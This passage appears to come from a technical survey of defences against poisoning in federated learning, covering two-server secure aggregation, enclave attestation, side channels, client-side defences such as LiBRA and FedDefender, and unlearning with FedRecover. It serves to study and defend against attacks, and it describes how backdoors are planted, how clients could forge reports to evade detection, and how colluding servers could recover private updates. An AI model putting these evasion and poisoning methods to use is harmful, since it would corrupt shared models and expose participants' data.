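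This kind of check catches updates that make the model worse on ordinary inputs, even if they are small enough to pass the norm check. It is unlikely to catch a backdoor, and an honest client whose data is unlike any other client's can still score badly on it.

The servers do most of the computation. With 100 clients and 200 validation examples, they run 20,000 predictions per round. A simple network with 60,000 weights needs about 60,000 multiplications per prediction, so the servers perform about 1.2 billion multiplications on shares each round. Choi and colleagues timed their system with three computing parties, of which at least two must be honest. Such protocols are usually faster than two-server ones, so these timings don't apply directly to a two-server system.

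### ELSA and servers that cheat

ELSA, a two-server system from 2023, checks only norms. Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues explain in *AlphaFL* that ELSA's clients supply the helper values, which saves the servers work but makes the uploads much larger. In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) compared ELSA with their own system and with Prio, an older design for private statistics. The table shows their results for 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and a limit on the largest entry. The upload times assume the average mobile speed.

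| System | Computation per client | Upload per client | Upload time | Computation per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 14.8 s | 59.1 MB | 32 s | 48.9 s |
| ELSA | 7.1 s | 51.6 MB | 28 s | 3.8 s |
| PRoVeFL | 0.18 s | 10 MB | 5 s | 1.5 s |

The plain update would be 0.4 MB, so an ELSA client uploads about 130 times as much, probably because it supplies helper values for every bit of every entry. Armadillo, at 32 bytes per entry, would need only a little over 3 MB, although its client would spend far longer on proofs. A second server therefore doesn't automatically make participation easy for a phone. The computing times in the table come from a machine with 112 logical processors, so a phone would take longer.

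ELSA keeps an honest client's update private even if one server cheats. But when a check fails, the honest server cannot tell whether the client sent bad data or the other server cheated. A cheating server can also falsify the final sum and so poison the model.

Jiang and colleagues close this gap with secret tags. Suppose the servers jointly hold a secret number, 7, that neither knows. The update 3 comes with the tag 3 × 7 = 21, and both are split into shares between the servers. If one server adds 1 to its share of the update, the update becomes 4 and the tag should be 28. The cheating server would have to add 7 to the tag, but it doesn't know that number, so the final check fails. In the less demanding version of the protocol, the clients know the secret number, so a client and a server that work together could forge a tag. A more demanding version protects against that too.

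AlphaFL also hides the norm bound. The servers calculate it from the clients' updates and exclude those that exceed it, without learning the bound or which clients failed, so an attacker cannot tune its update to a known limit. The version with lower overhead takes 25% to 79% longer than ELSA but needs less communication. Like other norm checks, AlphaFL is weak against persistent backdoors on rare inputs, and a malicious server can still stop a round.

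### TAPAS: one large server and one small one

ELSA's two servers do the same work, so both operators need machines and connections that can handle every update. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) gives nearly all the work to one large server and the rest to a small one. Clients encrypt their updates much as in Willow, but send the encrypted updates to the large server and the keys to the small one. Once the servers agree on which clients to include, the small server sends the sum of those clients' keys to the large one, which decrypts the total of their updates.

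The small server replaces Willow's committee. It receives only a short key from each client, however large the model is, and can run on a laptop or a small rented machine. With about 262,000 entries per update, TAPAS ran 17.5 times as fast as ELSA and 93 times as fast as Prio. Stronger versions of the protocol identify a server that cheats after the two servers have started exchanging messages, but in one of them the small server's computation grows with the size of the model.

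TAPAS enforces norm bounds by going back to zero-knowledge proofs by the clients, which Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou adapted from ACORN and Armadillo. With TAPAS, a second server needs far fewer resources, but phones still have to do the work that slows them down in Armadillo.

### Krum and FLTrust on encrypted updates

PRoVeFL can apply Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust with two or more servers. Each client encrypts its update so that the servers can calculate with it but can decrypt only if all of them cooperate. The client also multiplies its update by a secret random number, which the servers create jointly and publish only in encrypted form. For Krum, the servers compute the squared differences between the encrypted, masked updates and then decrypt the results. The same number scales every distance, so the ranking doesn't change and Krum selects the same client as it would without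 the mask.

Kasyap and colleagues report roughly 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, and only slightly less when 40% of clients are malicious. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the Krum aggregation rule needed 13 GB of traffic, the trimmed mean 2.3 GB and FLTrust 0.26 GB.

The masking still reveals roughly how large the differences are relative to each other. If two differences in the trimmed mean are 0.2 and 0.6 and the secret number is 7,000, the servers see 1,400 and 4,200, which shows that one is three times the other. Small random additions blur these numbers slightly, but they must stay small enough to preserve the ranking.

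The commitments are a more serious problem because, in the form that Kasyap and colleagues describe, they would expose the updates. To let the servers check each other, each client publishes a public number raised to the power of each entry in its update, without adding any randomness. If an entry has 65,536 possible values, anyone can compute all 65,536 powers and find the one that matches the published number.

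*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) moves the FLTrust calculation to the clients. One server holds the decryption key and calculates the reference update. Each client calculates its own trust score, encrypts its weighted update and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The other server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates. The first server then decrypts only the total.

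With 19,000 parameters, a round takes 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds when the server calculates the scores on encrypted data. With 304,000 parameters, a client on a desktop computer needs 76 seconds to encrypt its update and 8 seconds for the proof, which is surprisingly fast if the proof covers the encryption of every entry, as it is supposed to. Uploading the 128 MB would take another 69 seconds at the average mobile speed.

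### DSFL: sums of small groups

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) needs almost no cryptography because the servers examine sums over small groups of clients. Each client sends one server its update plus random noise and the other its update minus the same noise, so the mean of these two shares is the update. The servers combine shares only for groups of clients, and these groups overlap.

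A grid of nine clients illustrates the scoring. Eight send 1 and the attacker, in the middle, sends 50. Each row and each column forms a group of three:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall mean is 6.4. The groups without the attacker each have a mean of 1 and a squared distance of about 30 from the overall mean. The two groups with the attacker each have a mean of 17.3 and a squared distance of about 119. A client's score is the sum of its groups' squared distances, so the four corner clients each score 59, the four clients next to the attacker each score 148, and the attacker scores 237. The attacker's score is the highest, so the servers can find it without reading any individual update.

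DSFL keeps the clients whose scores are closest to the median, rather than those with the lowest scores. The median here is 148. The corner clients score 89 below it and the attacker scores 89 above it, so the rule cannot tell them apart. In Herath and colleagues' own ten-client example, some clients also belong to more groups than others, which raises their scores regardless of what they send.

A sum of three updates also protects a client much less than a sum of hundreds, because two colluding members can work out the third's update. With too many groups, the servers could solve the group sums as equations and recover every update, so Herath and colleagues use seven groups for ten clients, including one group that contains all ten.

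DSFL's predecessor, LSFL, leaked far more. For each client, one server sent the other a value equal to half the client's share, minus the overall mean. Suppose two clients' shares are 8 and 14 and the mean is 1, so the values are 3 and 6. If the first client reveals its share, the receiving server can double the difference between the values and add 8 to get the second client's share, 14. The server already holds the other share of each update, so it can recover every client's update with the help of a single colluding client.

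Herath and colleagues report that DSFL reached 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, against 52.6% for plain averaging. A round with ten clients took 56 milliseconds, about 2.5 times as long as plain averaging, and needed 1,088 KB of traffic, about twice as much. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, DSFL reached 68.6% under attack, while plain averaging without attackers reached 55.2%. Removing attackers cannot account for that difference, so the experiments are weak evidence for the filter.

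### Can one organisation run two independent servers?

If servers A and B pool their shares of client 3's update, they can add 58 and 45 to recover the 3. Ma and colleagues, who designed Armadillo, doubt that operators can prevent this. An organisation that trains a model can run both servers itself, but it then has to isolate them from each other, which Ma and colleagues call rarely realistic. It can also set up servers elsewhere, but this adds engineering work and operational risk. They note that industry has consistently used a single server.

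Fan and colleagues reply that collusion between servers is easier to prevent and monitor than collusion between a server and some of its many clients. The servers can belong to different organisations, or to different divisions of one company, and contracts, regulation and audits can deter them from colluding. This argument is reasonable for separate organisations with their own reputations to protect, but weak for two divisions under the same management, the arrangement Ma and colleagues criticise. Audits are also of limited use, because two operators can copy and combine their shares later without changing anything in the protocol.

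TAPAS better answers part of the objection. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, who also worked on Armadillo, argue that independence is easier to achieve when the servers don't have to be equally powerful. A university or a consumer organisation might be willing to run a small server but not a second data centre. Operators can also add more servers. In PRoVeFL, all the servers have to collude to decrypt an update, and going from two servers to four barely changed the client's computing time. But any one server can block decryption by going offline or refusing to cooperate.

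Two-server unlearning methods also depend on the servers staying separate. If the servers keep their shares of the clients' updates, they must stay separate for as long as the shares exist, because an operator that took over the other server years later could reconstruct old updates.

### How a client checks an enclave

An enclave allows the server to decrypt updates and run any rule on them, while the hardware is supposed to keep the operator out. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design. Before a phone uploads anything, it must verify which program will receive its data, a check called remote attestation.

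1. The operator publishes the program's source code and instructions for building it, so that outsiders can confirm which code produces which binary.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor measures the software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The phone receives this signed report together with an encryption key and a policy that lists the programs allowed to process its data.
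4. It checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it accepts. If everything matches, it encrypts its update with the key, uploads it and can go offline.

An ordinary content server can deliver the report and the key to the phone, so the phone and the enclave need not be online at the same time. The phone checks only one program, the ledger, which runs in an enclave and holds the decryption keys. The ledger releases a key only to other enclaves whose programs appear in the policy, so the phone doesn't have to check every program that will handle its update.

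The ledger also counts how often each program uses the data. Otherwise an operator could isolate a client's update by running the same aggregation with and without that client and subtracting the results.

Enclaves are not widely available on phones, so attestation doesn't show that the phone is honest. The server still needs a defence against poisoning, but it can choose almost any. In Eichner and colleagues' system, a program in the enclave can take individual updates as input, so it could compute a median, run Krum or compare updates with a root dataset as FLTrust does. The client only has to encrypt its update and upload it once, at close to its normal size.

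An enclave hides clients' updates from the operator but releases the result. Krum's result is one client's complete update, so the operator would receive that update even if the hardware worked perfectly. Eichner and colleagues normally require differential privacy for anything that leaves the system. With Krum, the noise added for privacy would have to hide a whole update, while with a mean over many clients it only has to hide each client's small contribution. FLTrust fits this arrangement better because it averages many updates.

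Enclaves could also do the training. Eichner and colleagues note that enclaves can train models too large to send over the network, including large language models, on data that clients upload. The phone then no longer has to do the heaviest work, and attackers can't write harmful updates directly, although they can still upload bad examples. However, this approach gives up the principle that raw data stays on the device.

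### What side channels reveal

A side channel reveals information through a program's behaviour rather than its output, for example its timing, message sizes or the order in which it reads memory. Robust rules can leak information this way because they treat clients differently. If an enclave runs Krum and then copies the selected update, the memory address shows which client sent it. A trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for every parameter, and an ordinary sorting program moves data in a pattern that depends on those values. An operator who observes the pattern could learn which client has the largest value without decrypting anything.

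Programmers can prevent this leak with a sorting network, which makes the same comparisons in the same order whatever the data. PRoVeFL sorts encrypted values with one such network, Batcher's odd–even mergesort. For 128 clients, this network needs 1,471 comparisons per parameter, while ordinary merge sort needs at most 769, so the protection roughly doubles the number of comparisons. The rest of the program needs similar protection against leaks.

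Eichner and colleagues exclude side channels from the guarantees of their first version. They also exclude flaws in the processor and physical attacks, such as reading signals between the processor and memory, for which they know of no remedy. The data centre's operator is best placed to carry out all of these attacks, and is one of the parties the enclave is supposed to protect clients from. The phone's check would still succeed during such an attack, because the enclave would be running exactly the code it reported.

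The damage from a break-in depends on what the enclave handles. If it filters plain updates, the attacker can read all of them. In Google's May 2026 analytics deployment, an attacker would find only encrypted contributions. Because they are encrypted, the enclave can add them up but cannot compute a median. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining enclaves with computation on shares in future systems. Two enclaves could each hold one share of every update and run the norm check together. An attacker would then have to break into both, but the servers would again have to do the slower arithmetic on shares.

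## Detection and defence on the client: LiBRA and FedDefender

To protect updates, two-server systems require the operator to find an independent partner, and enclaves require it to trust a hardware manufacturer. Client-side defences need neither, because they only change the software on the phone. *SPFL* (2023) notes that most server-side defences are hard to combine with cryptography that hides updates. A client can help by sending the server a short summary of its model, or by training in a way that makes a poisoned global model less harmful.

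### How a LiBRA client summarises its model

In LiBRA (October 2026), Tijani and colleagues let the server run Krum on small tables instead of full updates. Each table describes how one client's model responds to certain inputs. A classifier gives every input one score per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. After local training, the client makes its table in four steps.

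1. It generates ten images of random noise for each class. All clients start from the same noise.
2. It adjusts the pixels of each image in 1,000 steps to raise its own model's logit for that class. The model itself stays fixed.
3. It runs the finished images through the model and records the logits for all classes.
4. It averages the results over the ten images made for each class.

With $C$ classes, this gives $C$ rows of $C$ numbers. For ten classes the table takes up 400 bytes, however large the model is. An invented example with two classes shows how the server uses it:

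| Client | Logits for "cat" images (cat, dog) | Logits for "dog" images (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9, −5 | −4, 8 |
| Honest | 8, −5 | −4, 9 |
| Malicious | 6, 1 | −4, 9 |

The squared distance between the two honest tables is 1 + 1 = 2, while the squared distances from the malicious table to them are 46 and 40. The server uses these distances to calculate Krum's scores and applies the full update of the client with the lowest score. Tijani and colleagues adapted Multi-Krum and Bulyan in the same way. Clients therefore still upload their full updates, and the server reads those it selects.

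### Why 100 numbers can be enough

Krum uses only the order of the scores, so the tables can distort distances as long as malicious clients stay further from honest clients than honest clients are from each other. Tijani and colleagues calculated how much further they must be. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, so Krum adds up each client's six smallest squared distances. If any two honest tables are at most 1 apart, an honest client scores at most 6. The two malicious clients can send identical tables, so the distance between them adds nothing to their scores, but each score also includes five distances to honest clients. If each of these is at least 1.1, a malicious client scores at least 5 × 1.21 = 6.05, and Krum selects an honest client.

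In general, with $n$ clients of which $f$ are malicious, Krum selects an honest client if the malicious tables are further away by a fraction $\gamma$ that satisfies

$$(1+\gamma)^2 > \frac{n-f-2}{n-2f-1}$$

This condition does not include the number of model parameters. However, the proof assumes that the tables keep attackers at this distance, and only experiments can show whether they do. Tijani and colleagues also cite Johnson and Lindenstrauss's theorem that a few numbers per point can roughly preserve the distances between a small set of points. For ten clients and 100 numbers, the theorem allows squared distances to be off by about 54%. It also relies on random projections, and LiBRA's tables are not random projections.

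### How well the tables detect attackers

Tijani and colleagues trained one model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and two on CIFAR-10. Each round they selected 10 clients, or 12 for Bulyan, always including two malicious ones. Two attacks planted backdoors, with triggers of one and nine pixels, and two used wrong labels. In one of the 12 combinations of model and attack, the attack was too weak to test a defence because it largely failed even against plain averaging.

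In the other 11, the attacks succeeded less than 18% of the time against all three table-based rules. With the one-pixel trigger and the smaller CIFAR-10 model, the success rate was 98% under plain averaging, 10.6% under Krum and 9.9% under Krum with tables. Accuracy on normal images was 82%, 71% and 77% respectively, so adding tables recovered about half of the accuracy lost under Krum.

In the same setting, the attack succeeded 53% of the time against ordinary Bulyan and 10% against the version with tables. This is weak evidence that the tables detect attackers better, because all repeats used the same random seed. When both methods ranked the same set of updates, the results were almost the same, and each method had at least a 98.8% chance of ranking a malicious client as more distant than an honest one.

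The same comparison included a random projection of each update to ten numbers, which did worse. But the table was ten times larger, so the comparison doesn't show that it beats a projection of equal size. This matters because a client could calculate a 100-number projection without the 1,000 optimisation steps.

All these tests used evenly distributed data. A phone with no dog pictures would probably produce unusual logits for "dog", and the server might mistake it for an attacker. Tijani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the tables still separate malicious clients from honest ones when the honest clients hold different data.

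### What the table costs the client

Tijani and colleagues measured the extra work on an NVIDIA RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card.

| Model | Parameters | Local training | Making the table | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 29,130 | 1.25 s | 2.71 s | 217% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 552,362 | 4.96 s | 6.83 s | 138% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 4,909,002 | 24.11 s | 18.77 s | 78% |

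Using tables instead of full updates saves the server far less time than each client spends. For the largest model, the server took 30 milliseconds to select a client with tables and 242 milliseconds with full updates.

The clients in these tests trained for ten passes over their data each round. Many federations use fewer, which would also make the percentages higher. With one pass, making the table would take roughly 8 to 22 times as long as the training. Tijani and colleagues report that 100 steps worked about as well as 1,000 in earlier experiments with the two smaller models. Using 100 steps would cut the extra time to a tenth.

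The extra upload is negligible for ten classes, but it grows with the square of the number of classes. A keyboard model that predicts one of 10,000 words would need a table of 100 million numbers, or 400 MB.

### Evidence supplied by the suspect

A malicious client can forge its table. It could train one model honestly, make the table from that model and send it with a poisoned update. Tijani and colleagues did not test forged tables.

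An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without lying. The larger CIFAR-10 model has 4.9 million parameters but its table has only 100 numbers, so an attacker can change the parameters in millions of independent ways that hardly affect the table. It could search these for changes that plant a backdoor. The researchers describe this as the natural attack on their method, but did not test it either.

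The server could detect a forged table by recalculating it, because it receives the full update and knows the starting noise. This would take about three minutes on the same graphics card for ten clients and the larger CIFAR-10 model. The clients would then not need to make the tables. The server could also run Krum directly on the updates, which would take a quarter of a second.

Tables would be more useful if the server could not read the updates. The server could select several clients from their tables and then use secure aggregation to add up their updates. But it could not check that a table belonged to the update it came with. The sum would also hide little about each client's update, since the tested version of Multi-Krum selects only three of ten clients.

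Other defences have the same weakness. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026), clients report their training loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on their data. The server gives less weight to clients whose loss jumps or stops changing while it is still high. With one malicious client out of five, this gave 84% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 41% for plain averaging.

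The attacker in that test manipulated its reported loss, which is the quantity the defence monitors. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test a more sensible attacker, which would send a poisoned update while reporting a plausible, slowly falling loss. Plain averaging ignores the reported loss, so a false report alone cannot explain the drop to 41%. The attacker must have also interfered with the training in a way the researchers do not describe.

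A client's report is useful only if something shows that it matches the update the client sent. In ByzSFL, clients prove in zero knowledge that they calculated their trust scores correctly. SLVR tests updates on other clients' private examples instead of relying on the sender's report. In *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the server runs each client's model on a reference dataset and looks for low confidence or a bias towards one class. This check needs no self-reports, but the server has to read the updates.

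### FedDefender: training that tolerates poison

*FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of false reports because the server collects no evidence from clients. Instead, honest clients change how they train to allow for the possibility that the global model may already be poisoned. The method targets attacks that reduce overall accuracy. Each client performs two steps for every batch of examples.

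The first step trains the model to withstand disturbance. The client gives each example the label of one of its ten nearest neighbours, the examples that the model represents most similarly. Most neighbours belong to the same class, so only about 5% to 20% of the new labels are wrong. The client trains a temporary copy of the model on these labels for one training step. It then calculates the change that would make the copy predict the correct labels and applies that change to the original model.

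Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 3. Training on the correct labels moves it towards 4, training on the noisy ones moves it towards 0, and each step covers a fifth of the distance. The client first trains a temporary copy on the noisy labels, which moves it from 3 to 2.4. A step on the correct labels from 2.4 would add 0.32, so the client adds 0.32 to the original parameter, giving 3.32. Ordinary training on the correct labels would have given 3.2. In a large network, many such steps favour parameters that still give good predictions after small changes, such as those an attacker causes.

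In the second step, the client learns from the global model's predictions, which keeps clients' models from drifting apart when their data differ. But a poisoned global model makes wrong predictions, so the client mixes each prediction with the true label and gives the prediction more weight the better it agrees with the label.

For example, suppose the true class is the first of three and the global model assigns the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The cosine similarity between this prediction and the label is 0.12, so the client gives the prediction a weight of 12% and the label 88%. The resulting target is about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. (The full method also rescales the global model's confidence.)

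The client uses this target only to train an extra classifier attached to the middle of the network, because the last layers pick up wrong information more easily. The extra classifier and the main one then learn from each other, and the main one also trains on the true labels. When Park and colleagues replaced this step with ordinary learning from the global model, accuracy was lower than with no second step at all.

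### Results with and without a server-side defence

Park and colleagues trained image classifiers with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and selected ten each round. The table shows accuracy on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data without and with FedDefender. The LIE attack hides small changes within the normal variation of honest updates. STAT-OPT pushes the model in the opposite direction to honest updates.

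| Rule on the server | Wrong labels | LIE | STAT-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.8% → 78.2% | 73.4% → 79.7% | 73.7% → 79.8% |
| Median | 62.0% → 73.0% | 55.7% → 60.6% | 53.4% → 60.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.5% → 81.1% | 39.2% → 42.9% | 64.5% → 82.5% |
| Norm bound | 67.4% → 74.1% | 12.3% → 14.0% | 64.2% → 82.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 73.1% → 81.9% | 41.5% → 46.3% | 75.6% → 82.3% |

FedDefender improved every result. Plain averaging with FedDefender did better against wrong labels than Multi-Krum alone. But the norm bound still performed poorly under the LIE attack, even with FedDefender. Of the five rules in the table, plain averaging worked best under LIE, both with and without FedDefender.

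Some of FedDefender's improvement may not come from resisting attackers. With Multi-Krum and wrong labels, it added 6.6 percentage points when 10% of clients were malicious, 8.8 points at 20% and 5.5 points at 25%. If the gain came only from resisting poison, it would probably grow with the number of attackers. The second step also helps clients with uneven data, which could raise accuracy even without attackers. Park and colleagues report no test without attackers, which would have separated the two effects.

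FedDefender also gives no running times. For each batch, the client calculates three gradients instead of one, runs the global model once and searches for nearest neighbours, so training takes roughly three times as much computation. The client also has to keep the global model and a temporary copy in memory. If the language-model run on the iPhone 17 Pro had needed three times the computation, it would have taken more than five hours and used more than a full battery charge. FedDefender adds nothing to the upload and needs no extra messages.

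### Other defences in local training

A poisoned model can stay poisoned long after the attacker has left. In *FL-WBC*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) traced this to parameters that training by honest clients hardly corrects. In the simplest case, each training step multiplies the remaining effect of the attack by $1 - \eta H$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the curvature of the honest client's loss. With $\eta$ at 0.1, only 11% of the effect remains after ten steps if $H$ is 2, but all of it remains if $H$ is zero.

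The server cannot calculate this curvature because it depends on the clients' data. In FL-WBC, each honest client estimates the curvature from the difference between successive training steps and adds random noise to the parameters where the curvature is small. The client has to store two earlier copies of the model, which Sun and colleagues report as the only overhead.

FL-WBC was tested against attackers that wanted the model to misclassify one particular image. In attack rounds, five of the ten clients were malicious. FL-WBC removed the attack's effect within one round when data was evenly distributed and within five when it was not, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. The median and the trimmed mean failed to remove the effect within ten rounds, although the median cannot be expected to work when half the clients are malicious.

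*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) also acts on the curvature during local training. Combined with server-side defences, it often reduced the backdoor success rate from over 75% to under 10%, including when attackers struck in bursts.

These methods address targeted attacks. Park and colleagues tested FL-WBC and FedDefender against wrong labels on CIFAR-10. FL-WBC left accuracy almost unchanged (68.8% without it, 68.3% with it), while FedDefender raised accuracy to 78.2%. Park and colleagues did not test FedDefender against backdoors.

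Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, later tested an idea close to FedDefender's first step. Clients add a training penalty when small changes to the parameters would alter the model's output too much. Combined with various server-side rules, this typically raised accuracy under attack by 0.15 to 9.83 percentage points. It did not help when the attack had already ruined the model. The version that needs the least computation adds one gradient calculation per batch, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the weakest clients skip the defence.

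### What happens when attackers skip the defence

Attackers will not run these training methods, but the methods don't require it. They change only honest clients' updates, so they also work when secure aggregation hides every update from the server. However, a malicious update keeps its full weight in the average. In the five-client example, the attacker can still set the mean to any value, however carefully the other four clients train.

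The server therefore still has to limit what an attacker can send. Under secure aggregation, it could require clients to prove that their updates satisfy a norm bound, as in Armadillo, but a phone would then have to compute the proof as well as do the additional training. FedDefender's results with a norm bound also varied widely, from 14% accuracy under the LIE attack to 82.5% under STAT-OPT.

The defence also becomes weaker if many honest clients skip it to save battery. Guo and colleagues assume that most clients are honest and willing to defend themselves, which may not hold in a federation of mostly weak phones. FL-WBC is the easiest of these methods for such phones to run, if they have enough memory for two more copies of the model. FedDefender is better suited to hospitals or companies with their own servers, where tripling the training time is inconvenient but doesn't use battery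 power.

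## Unlearning from stored updates: FedRecover

Detecting an attacker does not repair the model, because a detector usually needs many updates from a client to identify an attacker reliably, and by then the server has already averaged those updates in. The server cannot return to an earlier clean model because nobody knows in which round the attack began. Retraining from scratch works, but every retained client must repeat the whole training.

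*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) moved most of that work to the server. During training, the server stores every global model and every client's update. Once it has removed the attackers, it goes back to the initial model and replays the training. In most rounds, it estimates each remaining client's update instead of asking the client to compute it. The method works with any detector and can also remove an honest client who wants to leave.

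### Why replaying the old updates fails

In the earlier five-client example, the model started at 0, the attack raised it to 10.8, and the four honest clients lowered it to 1.0 in the second round. Client 1, whose data favours a value of 1.0, sent an update of 1.0 in the first round and −9.8 in the second.

If the server replays both rounds with only the honest clients' stored updates, the first round correctly takes the model from 0 to 1.0. The second round takes it to −8.8, because the clients computed those updates from a model at 10.8. Cao and colleagues tested this kind of replay on four datasets, and the resulting models did little better than guessing.

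### Estimating what a client would have sent

FedRecover corrects each stored update for the difference between the two models. It works with gradients, which the server subtracts, so client 1's gradient in the second round was 9.8. The estimate for client $i$ in round $t$ is

$$\hat{g}_t^i = \bar{g}_t^i + \tilde{H}_t^i\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here $\bar{g}_t^i$ is the gradient the client originally sent, $\bar{w}_t$ is the global model it received then, and $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered model at the same point in the replay. The matrix $\tilde{H}_t^i$ approximates the client's Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes when the parameters change.

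With one parameter, the Hessian is a single slope, which is 1 in the example. The recovered model is at 1.0 where the original was at 10.8, so the estimate for client 1 is 9.8 + 1 × (1.0 − 10.8) = 0. The other three estimates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0, which sum to 0, so the model stays at 1.0, as it would have if the server had retrained it.

For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. The server never builds it, because it only needs the Hessian's product with one vector, the difference between the two models. It estimates this product with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that works from past observations. Whenever a client sends a fresh gradient during the recovery, the server records the difference between the two models in that round and the difference between the fresh and stored gradients. If the models differ by 2 and the gradients by 6, the gradient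 changes by about 3 per unit of distance in that direction. L-BFGS first assumes the same rate of change in every direction, then adjusts this guess to fit the recorded pairs.

FedRecover keeps only the two latest pairs for each client, so it has measured the slope in at most two of a million independent directions. Its estimates are likely to get worse once the models differ in other directions. Each client also needs its own approximation. When Cao and colleagues used one for all clients, as an earlier attack detector had done, the recovered model could perform close to random guessing.

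### Four occasions for calling clients back

Estimation errors accumulate over hundreds of rounds, so the server still asks clients for real updates on four occasions.

1. Warm-up. In the first 20 rounds, all retained clients train and send their updates. These give L-BFGS its first pairs, and FedRecover cannot run without them.
2. Periodic correction. After that, all clients send a real update every 10 rounds, which also refreshes the pairs. Without this step, the error on handwritten digits rose from 7% to 37%.
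3. Abnormality fixing. If any entry of an estimate is larger than a threshold, the server asks that client for the real update. It sets the threshold from the stored history, so that in any round at most one in a million entries of the original updates exceeded it. Without this step, the error was 26%.
4. Final tuning. All clients train in the last 5 rounds, so that the recovery doesn't end on an estimate. This made little difference on the digits, but on a dataset of shopping records it reduced the error from 18% to 13%.

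FedRecover needs the estimated updates as well as the real ones. When Cao and colleagues kept the warm-up, correction and final rounds but left out the estimates, the error on digit classification was 61%.

### What a client has to do

Suppose training took 1,000 rounds and the operator chooses 20 warm-up rounds, a correction every 20 rounds and 5 final rounds. The 975 rounds in between contain 48 corrections, so each client works in 20 + 48 + 5 = 73 rounds, about 7% of what retraining would require. A client also works in any other round in which its estimate looks abnormal.

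With the default settings and the 2,000 rounds that Cao and colleagues used for the digits, the same calculation gives 222 rounds. In one test they reported savings for individual clients, all between 88.5% and 88.9%. This corresponds to 222 to 230 rounds, so abnormality fixing added at most about eight rounds.

Being online at the right time may be harder for a phone than doing the work. Ordinary retraining can use whichever retained clients are available, but FedRecover needs particular ones, because it pairs a stored gradient with a fresh one from the same client for the same round. The exact rounds must also run in order, since each estimate depends on the model before it. If the server waited a day each round for every phone to be charging, 73 rounds would take more than ten weeks. If a phone has been replaced, it can't supply fresh gradients, and the server has no basis for correcting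 that phone's old updates.

Retraining can also reduce communication if clients do more work in each round. In most of Cao and colleagues' tests, clients processed one batch per round. When they processed 50, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation. A few hospitals with their own servers might prefer retraining this way because it requires no stored history.

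### How close the recovered model comes to retraining

The main tests used images of digits and clothing, shopping records, and motion data from the smartphones of 30 real users. In the most demanding example, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in a digit classifier that the server trained with the trimmed mean, and the backdoor worked every time. FedRecover and retraining both reduced its success rate to 1% and reached an error of 7%, but FedRecover saved clients an average of 88% of the work of retraining.

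In tests with an untargeted attack, FedRecover stayed close to retraining even when the detector missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients, except with plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. Missed attackers can send new malicious updates only in the few rounds when the server asks for real ones. In the other rounds, the server estimates their updates from those they sent during the original training, so earlier poison can still get into the recovered model. More recent work has shown that a better attack can exploit the rounds with real updates.

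Cao and colleagues also proved a bound on the distance between the recovered model $\hat{w}_t$ and the retrained model $w_t$:

$$\lVert \hat{w}_t - w_t \rVert \le \left(\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\right)^t \lVert \hat{w}_0 - w_0 \rVert + \frac{1-\left(\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\right)^t}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}}\,\eta M$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the clients' losses, and $M$ is the largest error of any estimate. The first term comes from different starting points and shrinks toward zero over time. For small steps, the second term approaches roughly $2M/\mu$, so a recovery with perfect estimates would end at the retrained model.

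The proof assumes that every client's loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and that the step size is small. It also assumes that the server uses plain averaging without abnormality fixing and has detected every attacker. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the 88% result used the trimmed mean, so the theorem does not cover it. Finally, the proof assumes, without showing it, that the estimation error stays below some $M$, which is what an operator would most like to know.

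### What the server has to store

For a model with one million parameters, storing the updates of 100 clients over 1,000 rounds takes 400 GB at four bytes per number. The global models add only 4 GB. Cao and colleagues needed at most 200 GB in their experiments. They estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier. With the same clients and rounds, a model with 10 million parameters would need about 4,000 TB. Hard disks are good enough for this, but the operator has to pay for them from the first round, even if nobody ever attacks or leaves.

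*Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning* (Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger, 2025) reduces the stored history by keeping only a random subset of the clients' updates in each round, at lower precision. It reports only a small loss of accuracy. However, the server adds up the retained clients' old updates unchanged, an approach that failed in the FedRecover tests. The results therefore don't show whether FedRecover's estimates would still work with a compressed history. L-BFGS might be sensitive to compression because it relies on small differences between gradients.

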